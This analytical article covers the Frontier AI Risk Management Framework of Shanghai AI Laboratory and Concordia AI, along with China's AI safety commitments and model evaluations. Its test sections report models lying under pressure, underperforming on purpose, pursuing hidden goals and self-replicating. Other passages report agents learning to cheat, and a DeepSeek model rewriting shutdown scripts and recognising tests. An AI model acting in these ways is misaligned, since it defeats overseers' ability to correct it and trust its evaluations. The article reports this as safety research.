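# The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

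## The two authors, and what Chinese developers had promised before July 2025

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a guide for developers of general-purpose AI on how to identify, measure and contain the most severe risks of their models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published version 1.0 in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. No law requires anyone to follow it, so the main question is whether any Chinese developer has publicly committed to applying the framework, or an equivalent of its own, to its models.

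### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory debuted in July 2020 at the World AI Conference, China's flagship AI event, held in Shanghai every summer. It describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute". It is also an AI developer, so it is among those the framework addresses. The laboratory's *Intern Large Models* lists its series of language, vision and science models, which anyone can download. The largest, Intern-S1-Pro, came out on 4 February 2026. It has a trillion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active on any one problem, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

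The laboratory also tests other developers' models. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an admiring article on a portal of the state news agency, describes students there testing models with trick questions. One question asked for a description of the "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa, and the models failed to detect that no such desert exists. The laboratory's platform had tested nearly a hundred large models by August 2025. Not all of this work concerns catastrophe. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, looked at evaluations by the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions. Some check for output that the government thinks harmful to China's image, and others check whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. They add that the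 quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文) is the laboratory's director and chief scientist, and also holds a chair at Tsinghua University. He still held both laboratory posts in July 2026, when 范 and 江 (2026) interviewed him for *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*.

Concordia AI (安远AI) publishes a newsletter and long reports on AI safety in China, keeps databases of Chinese safety research and evaluations, and brings Chinese and foreign experts together, including at its own forum during the World AI Conference. It does not build large models. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was once an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a speaker's page for a Singapore conference. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile by the British-based Centre for the Governance of AI, places Concordia's offices in Beijing and Singapore and lists Tse as an adviser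 to the World AI Conference and an expert member of the safety committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the body behind the industry commitments described below. Neither profile mentions who funds Concordia.

Concordia therefore takes part in Chinese AI governance and also reports on it in its newsletter, so its involvement may influence its assessments of how well that governance is going.

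### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which AI capabilities or risks would be unacceptable, how the developer tests for them, and what it will do if they appear. The American evaluation group METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy took effect that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards.

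The practice spread quickly among companies outside China. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve with a published policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve policies describe measures to stop people misusing a model after release, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

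### The 45-degree law and the call for red lines

Two ideas from 2024 feed into the Chinese framework, one from each author.

Zhou presented his "AI-45° law" at the World AI Conference on 4 July 2024. *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024), a newspaper report from the same day, describes the chart he showed. The horizontal axis was AI capability, which Zhou said was growing exponentially. The vertical axis was safety, where the usual techniques (attacking a model to find its weaknesses, labelling its output, adding guardrails) were scattered and came after the fact. Zhou said AI development was limping as a result, and blamed a gap in investment, since safety research had far less talent, computing power and commercial drive behind it. Under his law, development should roughly follow the 45-degree diagonal over the long run, with safety and capability rising together. Short-term swings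 are acceptable, but a developer should not stay below the line for long.

It should not stay above the line for long either, because too much caution would hold back development and industrial use. This half of the law probably helps explain why officials like the law. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's state planning agency, cited the law as a leading domestic example of thinking on frontier safety. By July 2026 Zhou had told 范 and 江 that people used to think of the relation between development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he preferred to compare it to climbing a mountain, where each step up has to land on safe ground.

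Zhou and three colleagues at the laboratory set out the law in full in a position paper of 24 December 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) states that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, with some flexibility "within a defined range". They do not give the range when they state the law, or a unit for either axis. An angle of 45 degrees means little without units, so the law works better as a slogan about priorities than as a test of whether a developer complies.

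The more usable part of the paper is a pair of lines drawn on the same chart. The red line marks outcomes that could be catastrophic and irreversible. The paper takes five of these from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The yellow line is an early-warning threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the red line. Basic testing is enough until a model crosses the yellow line, after which the developer must provide more rigorous assurance and follow stricter safety protocols. Yang and colleagues say they mean the yellow line to "complement and extend" existing policies such as Anthropic's, so the idea clearly has foreign origins.

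The red area sits at the lower right of the chart, where capability is high and safety is low, which suggests that a very capable model could stay out of it if its safeguards were strong enough. The yellow line, though, depends only on capability. The paper does not specify whether a developer should count a dangerous ability against a model before or after taking its safeguards into account.

The lines also may not have been part of the idea from the start. Concordia AI dates them to Zhou's speech of July 2024, but the report by 郜 and colleagues, which covers the diagonal and Zhou's technical programme for reaching it, does not mention any lines.

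Tse had spoken at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two months before Zhou's speech. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit, the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited. According to the transcript that Concordia AI published, Tse argued that because nobody knows how fast general-purpose AI will progress and the stakes are high, governments should apply the precautionary principle and agree on red lines, which he defined as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community".

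Tse's plan had three parts:

- Countries would first agree on concrete red lines. Tse suggested starting from the Bletchley Declaration's worries about disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and from the five red lines that scientists had recently agreed on in Beijing. He also wanted chemistry and other hazardous sciences to get the attention that biology was getting.
- An international network of testers would then look continuously for early-warning indicators, so that the world would know when a model anywhere was coming close to a red line.
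- Crossing a threshold would trigger a response agreed in advance, such as compulsory safety research, further assurances and human oversight until the developer had shown the model to be safe.

Zhou's paper later used the same five Beijing red lines, from the same series of dialogues, and also used "early warning indicators" to explain its yellow line. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI were therefore drawing on the same ideas well before they published together. Their audiences differed, with Tse asking governments for an international agreement and Zhou and his colleagues outlining a research programme. The framework of July 2025 applies the red lines and early warnings to individual developers.

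### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made promises of their own the day before the ministers met in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists only one Chinese company among them, Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models now called Z.AI. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and does not attribute their absence to a simple lack of interest.

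The text is fairly demanding for a voluntary one. In the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the title AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promises to:

- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
- check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and monitor how close it is to doing so;
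- describe in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Signatories also had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, showing how they had done all this. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The British government added two more Chinese developers to the signatories on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). MiniMax makes multimodal models and character chatbots, and 01.AI is an open-source developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. They had three days, including a weekend, to meet the deadline, while Zhipu had had almost nine months. The text sets no later deadline for companies that sign late. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese companies known to have promised, before July 2025, to publish a frontier safety framework.

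### The Chinese industry commitments

Many more Chinese companies had by then signed milder commitments at home. On 24 December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance announced that seventeen companies had endorsed its AI Safety Commitments. One of the alliance's close partners is CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is the industry ministry's think tank. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the companies. They include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, ByteDance's cloud arm Volcano Engine, and all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, but not Moonshot AI, one of the country's leading developers of open models.

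The companies made six promises: to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and advance research on frontier safety. Singer thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired these promises because the wording was so similar. He saw a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea before converging with it.

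However, the two texts differ greatly on severe risks. The Chinese text has no provision for companies to publish a frontier safety framework or to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce. The nearest thing to a threshold is a "risk baseline", which each company sets for itself and which has no stated consequence. The testing clause names industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but not weapons or cyberattacks. Frontier risks appear only in the sixth promise, in which companies undertake to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Singer suggests an economic reason for the gap: red lines might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI.

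There are still reasons to take the document seriously. The alliance's earlier recommendations, from 2019 and 2020, fed into China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, as Singer points out, so a pledge of this kind can shape later regulation. CAICT also followed up by asking signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It encouraged signatories to share their risk evaluation methods, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken, but noted that nothing enforces them.

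CAICT led the release of an updated version on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference. Five more companies had signed since December, bringing the total to 22. The five, Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, make phones, network equipment and security software and are not leading model developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory took part in the release but was not a signatory. The update added a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and changed the sixth. In the text printed by 汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Neither the fields nor the scenarios are specified. The update also removed the reference to agents and robots and the phrase about uncontrollable elements, which was the only part of the December version that touched on loss of control.

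CAICT had meanwhile posted 43 short online summaries of how companies were carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to reveal much about any one company. At the session where the update came out, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the text that the companies signed does not mention any of these weapons.

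## What the framework asks of developers, from version 1.0 to version 2.0

The framework has six stages, which Concordia AI lists as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer that followed them would start considering a model's risks before training and keep reviewing them after release.

### The six stages

The developer begins by identifying how its model could cause severe harm. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the possibilities into four domains according to where the threat comes from:

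- Misuse, where outsiders deliberately use a model to cause harm.
- Loss of control, where AI systems end up outside anyone's control with no clear way back. This can happen because human oversight gradually wears away, or because a system actively undermines it.
- Accidents, where an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgment sets off a chain of failures in critical infrastructure.
- Systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI in a society whose institutions have not adapted to it, more than from what any one model can do.

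The developer next sets thresholds for its own models, using the red and yellow lines from the laboratory's 2024 position paper. It draws these lines through what the framework calls E-T-C analysis, which considers the deployment environment (E), the threat source (T) and the enabling capability (C) together. The environment includes the model's users, the rules that apply to them, the infrastructure and the available oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a criminal group or the model's own tendency to resist control. The enabling capability is what the model would have to be able to do for the harm to happen. From these the developer works out a concrete threat scenario, which gives the yellow line, and the unacceptable outcome that scenario could lead to, which gives the red line.

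This improves on the position paper, where the yellow line depended only on capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion to version 2.0 for open-weight models, points out that a change of environment can alter a model's risk considerably even if its capabilities stay the same. It also argues that proprietary models can tolerate higher thresholds because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. That suggests a developer may take its safeguards into account when deciding how close a model is to a line, a question the position paper had left open.

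*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes three rounds of assessment in the analysis stage of version 1.0. Before development, the developer predicts the model's capabilities from scaling laws, which relate the computing power and data used in training to performance. It then assesses the finished model before deployment and keeps monitoring it afterward. The early prediction is probably the least reliable of the three, since scaling laws are much better for forecasting a model's average error than for forecasting when it will acquire a specific dangerous skill.

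Evaluation means comparing the results with the lines and putting the model in a zone. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report that accompanied version 1.0, gives the consequences of each:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen mitigations and control deployment |
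| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately mitigated the risks |

These definitions contain no numbers. Tests produce scores, but someone still has to judge which risks are "manageable" and when a mitigation is adequate. Under the red zone's wording, a company could also stop deploying a dangerous model but continue to develop it, although some of the worst loss-of-control scenarios could begin inside the company.

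The zone then determines the mitigations. Version 2.0 relies heavily on measures a developer can take while it runs the model on its own servers, such as restricting access, monitoring use and withdrawing a release that causes problems.

The last stage, governance, deals with how a developer organises its risk management and what it tells outsiders. The companion follows the stages of version 2.0, and its governance chapter covers internal governance, transparency and oversight by society. AI45Lab also recommends repeating assessments periodically and giving each a version number so readers can follow changes.

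### Cyber offense, from threat to zone

Cyber offense shows how the stages fit together. The threat source is an outside attacker, so the risk counts as misuse. A model could help the attacker in two main ways, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" and "autonomy" in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Uplift means the model helps a human attacker work faster or attempt something that was previously too hard, while autonomy means it carries out the attack from beginning to end. The laboratory tested both in the first edition of the technical report and in the one that followed in February 2026.

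The laboratory tested uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, a common exercise in computer security. The model has to get into a server and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges draw on the separate skills an attack requires, including breaking into websites, reverse engineering and cryptography. The model worked as an agent with standard hacking tools, and its deployment environment was a sandbox isolated from real targets.

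The test for autonomy was closer to an actual attack. A model had to analyse a system's vulnerabilities and develop a working exploit, planning and writing the code itself.

None of the 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested in July 2025 crossed the yellow line for cyber offense, so all of them fell in the green zone, which would permit routine deployment with monitoring. The lab also rated each risk on a six-dot scale. It gave two dots to each of the two cyber tests and three to persuasion, where most models had reached the yellow zone.

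The capture-the-flag results explain why the laboratory was not more worried. According to Liu and colleagues, models quickly solved challenges of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complicated reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors. Breaking into a defended network requires the skills these models lacked. But developers are working hard to improve these general skills for ordinary programming, so a green result in this area may not last long.

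The laboratory had already noticed that newer models were scoring gradually lower on safety for cyber offense, even though they remained in the green zone. A developer that looked only at the zone would miss the decline. Under the 45-degree law, safety should rise with capability, so the decline ought to be a warning in itself.

### What the July 2025 tests found

The technical report covered 18 models released before 10 July 2025. Anyone could download thirteen of them: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from the French company Mistral. The other five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The smallest model had 7 billion parameters, and the largest whose size was public had 685 billion. Concordia staff contributed to the report.

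The results differed a lot between areas:

| Area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Finding flags on servers and building exploits | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and refusal of inappropriate requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
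| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow an assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself onto other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
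| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No tested model entered the red zone, but the laboratory concluded too broadly that this was true of "all recent frontier AI models". It had tested OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but not stronger models that the same companies had already released, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The strongest models are the most likely to enter the red zone, so the tests could not rule out that one had.

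The test for AI research looked for hidden goals, which matter because a model with such goals could do a lot of damage if developers let it do their research. It did not measure whether a model could improve AI systems on its own, although the area's name suggests that it did. A model with a green result could therefore be very good at AI research, or too weak a researcher for its goals to matter much.

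For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not say which zone most models belonged in. It tested what the models knew about hazards, how readily they refused inappropriate requests and how well they found mistakes in laboratory procedures. But a model can score well on such tests without making a weapon much easier to produce, and the laboratory wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to claim more. This admission was sensible, but it left developers without a clear instruction. If "we cannot rule out yellow" counts as green, a model is deployed routinely because evidence is lacking, whereas if it counts as yellow, most of the models needed stronger safeguards.

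Collusion also had no zone, but that was because the laboratory classes it as a systemic risk, which nobody can assess from a model's capability alone. Accident risks, the framework's remaining domain, were outside the seven areas.

Persuasion caused the most practical difficulty. Most of the 18 models, so at least ten, were in the yellow zone. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so anyone could download at least five of the yellow models. The framework calls for controlled deployment in the yellow zone, but a developer cannot control the deployment of a model that people are already running on their own computers. Taken literally, the technical report implies that several well-known models should not have been released as they were. Either the yellow line for persuasion was too strict, or the framework did not yet work for open-weight models.

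### The February 2026 edition

Version 1.5 updated the technical report and left the framework at version 1.0. Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, released before the end of January 2026. This time eight were Chinese, from Moonshot AI, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Tencent and Alibaba. The American models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which made the selection stronger than in 2025.

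The new edition covered cyber offense, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It did not cover biological and chemical risks, so the biggest uncertainty from July 2025 remained. AI45Lab recommends that developers track risks over time, but the summary table also no longer gave a zone for each test, which makes it harder to do this by comparing the two editions.

The researchers made the cyber tests considerably harder by adding 17 complex scenarios to their benchmark for autonomous attacks, bringing it to 32 environments. They also tried a defence in which an attacking AI and a defending AI repeatedly compete over the same system, and found that it improved the success rate of vulnerability repairs.

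Reasoning models had become much more persuasive than earlier generations. A new training method reduced opinion-shift scores by up to 62.36% without harming general abilities. This edition focused on models persuading other models, and the training appears to make a model harder to persuade. That would help when AI agents deal with each other, but it would not protect a person talking to a manipulative chatbot.

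The work on deception produced perhaps the most useful finding for developers. Liu and colleagues mixed flawed data into otherwise normal training data and found that 1 to 5% was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Reducing the share of flawed data helped only marginally. A developer could therefore create a deceptive model by accident, and cleaning up most of the data would not necessarily prevent this.

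The researchers also studied what they call "misevolution", where an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates memories and tools. For instance, it might learn to cheat on its goals or reuse an unsafe tool. Reminding the agent to be safe gave only superficial protection. Misevolution is a problem for a framework that sorts models into zones before release, because an agent can change afterwards while the underlying model stays the same. The third round of analysis, monitoring after deployment, therefore matters more for such agents.

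The team watched agents built with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reading and responding to other agents' posts did not seem to make these agents less safe, although Liu and colleagues worded this cautiously. For self-replication, they added a scenario in which a model with limited resources faced repeated threats of termination, to see whether it would try to survive by copying itself.

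### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it keeps the basic design, including the six stages and the two kinds of line, and its risks still include misuse and accidents.

The framework sets out specific red lines in four areas: cyber offense, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The July 2025 tests used narrower categories, treating deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication as separate areas, though all three would fit under loss of control. Chemical weapons are not a separate area in the framework, but they may be grouped with biological threats.

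Tse and colleagues acknowledge that many of the mitigations in version 2.0 work only if the developer keeps control of the model after release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see what they do with it, and users can remove its safeguards through further training. The same difficulty had come up a year earlier with the persuasion results. It affects China more than most countries because so many of its leading developers release their weights.

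In response, Concordia wrote the open-weight companion with Z.AI. The companion adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but recommends more cautious triggers for action in pre-release tests, because a developer will have fewer ways to correct a mistake after release.

### Who decides, and who checks

The framework is voluntary, so Shanghai AI Laboratory could not require DeepSeek or Meta to act on the zones it assigned to their models.

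The laboratory did not test its own models either. None from its Intern series was among the 18 models it tested in July 2025 or the 13 it tested in February 2026. This may simply be because both selections favoured well-known models from large developers. Still, testing its own models would have been the easiest way to show other developers how to follow the framework.

Each developer would decide for itself whether its model had crossed a line, and it would have a reason to be lenient, because a red result means stopping work on a product. The zone definitions contain no numbers, which makes leniency easier, since two developers could get the same test score and honestly disagree about the zone. The laboratory calls its lines "preliminary boundaries" that reflect its current understanding. That is fair, because nobody knows exactly how much capability makes a catastrophe likely, and a precise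 number chosen too early could be worse than none. Still, it means the framework depends on developers applying it in good faith.

Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* argued that developers' own assessments lack standardisation and independent verification, and that one-off outside evaluations do not show how risks change. Concordia therefore launched a platform in 2025 that monitors models from 15 leading developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The platform is a useful check because developers do not have to agree to take part. By August 2026 its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* called a "key threshold". The relatively reassuring results of July 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

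A developer can also invite an outside evaluator, as DeepSeek did for its V4 Pro 0813 model. Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) in November. DeepSeek paid for the work, but the fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. Concordia designed the tests and ran them through the model's public interface, without access to its inner workings.

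It found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas tested. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safety depended heavily on the environment, as E-T-C analysis would suggest. In 40% of relevant test cases without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off, compared with 12% with guardrails. Attackers who adapted their methods reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, but anyone running the downloaded model can leave them out.

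The shutdown figures may be unreliable because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised that it was in a test. Even an independent evaluator could place a model in the wrong zone if the model behaves differently when it notices an evaluation.

The assessment is good evidence that outside verification of a leading Chinese model is possible. It is less helpful as a test of the framework, because Concordia's summary compares the model with its predecessor, its rivals and some human baselines but does not place it in a green, yellow or red zone. DeepSeek would still have to decide for itself what the framework required.

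## How Concordia AI presented the framework, 2025 to 2026

### The launch in July 2025

Shanghai AI Laboratory had the more prominent platform for the launch. It helped organise a plenary on scientific frontiers, one of the main sessions at the World AI Conference of 26 to 28 July 2025. Zhou Bowen gave a keynote there and, according to Concordia AI, proposed a five-level scale for classifying advanced AI and setting safety standards for it. A system at the fourth level, "Architect", would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou thought it would need the ability to reflect on itself to stay safe.

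Zhou also announced SafeWork, the laboratory's collection of safety projects, which included the framework under the name SafeWork-F1. The other three projects were more technical: the use of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, on code written by AI agents; a platform for training safe reasoning models faster; and a reasoning model that the laboratory had trained with safety in mind. The framework was therefore part of a research programme, and companies had nothing to sign. They could make promises at a different plenary, on development and safety, where CAICT released the updated industry commitments.

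Concordia's newsletter on the conference described the framework twice. Its account of Zhou's plenary quoted the laboratory's website, which describes the framework as "a guideline for general-purpose AI model developers". A list of Concordia's own publications at the end of the newsletter called it "China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI models".

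That claim is reasonable if it means guidance to developers on severe risks. China already had official rules on AI safety in a broader sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a series of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Chinese companies that had promised a frontier safety framework at Seoul had not delivered one, so there was little comparable guidance.

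The newsletter also said that the framework resembled "frontier AI safety frameworks globally". Its contents are similar, but unlike a company's own policy, it does not commit anyone to following it. AI Frontiers described the framework as the laboratory's "own risk mitigation strategy", although the laboratory wrote it for developers in general.

A month before it opened, Carnegie Endowment (2025) had called the conference an "early litmus test" for the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new coalition of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie wanted to see how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The framework provides little evidence on either question, because it is neither a statement by China's leaders nor a commitment by a company. It does show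 that a state-backed laboratory took severe risks seriously enough to write detailed guidance.

### The State of AI Safety in China reports

Concordia released its *State of AI Safety in China (2025)* report at the same conference. The two publications are easy to confuse, but the newsletter lists them as separate releases. The report surveys the field from May 2024 to June 2025, a period that ended a month before the framework came out. The claim about China's first comprehensive framework comes from the newsletter, and the offer of a guideline for other developers comes from the laboratory's website, not from the report.

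Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said in a talk, *AI Policy in China*, that the series covers policy, technical research, China's positions abroad, expert and public opinion, and industry practice. Tse has since quoted some of the 2025 edition's findings. That edition documented about 31 Chinese groups, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong, that had published several papers on AI safety.

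The 2026 edition was published on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website. It was the first edition published after developers had had version 1.0 for a year. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) brought some of Concordia's newer figures to the general press. Concordia had counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. The comparison probably comes from the 2026 edition, because the previous one stopped at June 2025.

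An increase of more than half is substantial, though the comparison covers only two months. EconoTimes added that the research groups were concentrated at universities and that there were no figures on how much money reached independent researchers. The count is a good sign for the field but much weaker evidence about developers, who can ignore a university paper as easily as a voluntary framework.

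### Tse's case abroad

Tse addressed American readers in Time magazine on 13 August 2025, in an article titled *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He argued against the view that China does not care about AI safety and that any American caution therefore hands China the lead. Tse thought this view was wrong about China and dangerous as policy. He quoted Ding Xuexiang, China's top technology official, who had said at Davos that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

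The evidence in the opening paragraphs, which Tse's organisation reposted in its newsletter, is mostly about the government:

- Xi Jinping had chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks.
- The national emergency response plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators required safety assessments before the release of generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products.
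- China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined.

The framework does not appear in this opening case, although it was less than three weeks old. Leaving it out was probably sensible, because Tse needed to show that people with power in China cared about safety, and voluntary guidance would not have shown that.

The removal of 3,500 products, which Tse lists, is evidence of strict regulation, but products can break Chinese rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, including their political content. China Media Project had made this objection two weeks earlier. It supported dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argued that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The emergency plan is better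 evidence for Tse's case, because it puts AI alongside pandemics, which suggests a concern with catastrophe rather than censorship.

He made that point himself that autumn in *Chinese AI*, a long interview on the American podcast Cognitive Revolution. He took the plan as a sign that Beijing did not see AI "simply as a content control issue". He also said that a Politburo study session matters more than a similar White House meeting might, because local officials study the leadership's statements to learn its priorities, and investors and companies watch them closely. He conceded that people may interpret the same signal differently.

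In this interview, Tse said that Concordia helps leading AI laboratories and companies develop safety frameworks, and gave the work with Shanghai AI Laboratory as an example. He called the result "the first comprehensive framework" for managing critical risks from general-purpose AI. Taken literally, this is wrong, since companies outside China had been publishing frontier safety frameworks since 2023. He probably left out the word "China's" by mistake, because the podcast's notes include it. The notes incorrectly give the number of models covered by the accompanying technical report as more than 20, when it covered 18.

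The same notes list risk management frameworks among the possible routes to cooperation between China and the United States, along with shared red lines and emergency protocols. Tse had proposed a similar plan to governments at Seoul. A framework that looks familiar to American developers could give the two sides a common vocabulary even if they never sign an agreement.

Tse said, however, that Chinese entrepreneurs and policymakers talk much less than Americans about when human-level AI will arrive, and that companies concentrate on useful products, self-sufficiency and profit. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025, which sets out how AI should spread through the economy, did not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. This focus may reassure Americans who fear a race, but it is in tension with the framework, because a company that rarely thinks about very powerful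 AI has less reason to write down what it would do if its model began to escape control.

### The monitoring platform

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025, after offering a preview around the time of the podcast. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents it as the first platform in China focused on catastrophic risks. Concordia uses benchmarks and deliberate attacks to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other developers, and turns the results into risk indices that it can track from quarter to quarter. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the indices had risen by 17% to 50%, depending on the type of risk.

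The report for the first quarter of 2026 was more mixed. Concordia AI's summary was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating. Version 2.0 of the platform came out on 19 July 2026, shortly before Concordia announced the severalfold rise in August. Some of that rise may come from the new version, so it would be unwise to treat the earlier percentages and the later multiples as a single trend.

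The platform and the framework overlap, but they divide up risk differently. The framework has specific red lines for persuasion, which the platform leaves out. The platform tracks chemical risks separately, but the framework has no red lines specifically for them. Concordia's August headline also referred to models crossing a "key threshold", a term the framework does not use. A model that crosses this threshold has not necessarily crossed any of the framework's yellow or red lines.

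Concordia is missing an opportunity to publish a green, yellow or red zone for each model every quarter. Its framework needs regular measurements, and its platform produces them. Developers who disagreed with a model's zone would at least have to explain why.

### The launch of version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the framework came out in July 2026, the same month as that year's World AI Conference, which Xi Jinping attended for the first time. Concordia held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at the conference on 19 July, with speakers including Zhou, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy.

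More than 20 experts and policymakers took part, and the organisers released five results, according to Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). The article does not name the results, but says they range from technical tools and grading standards to emergency plans and an overview of the industry, and that they form a complete system for managing AI safety. The monitoring platform was presumably one of the tools, since Concordia launched a new version of it at the conference that day. Version 2.0 of the framework was probably also among the five, because frontier risk management was one of the forum's three themes.

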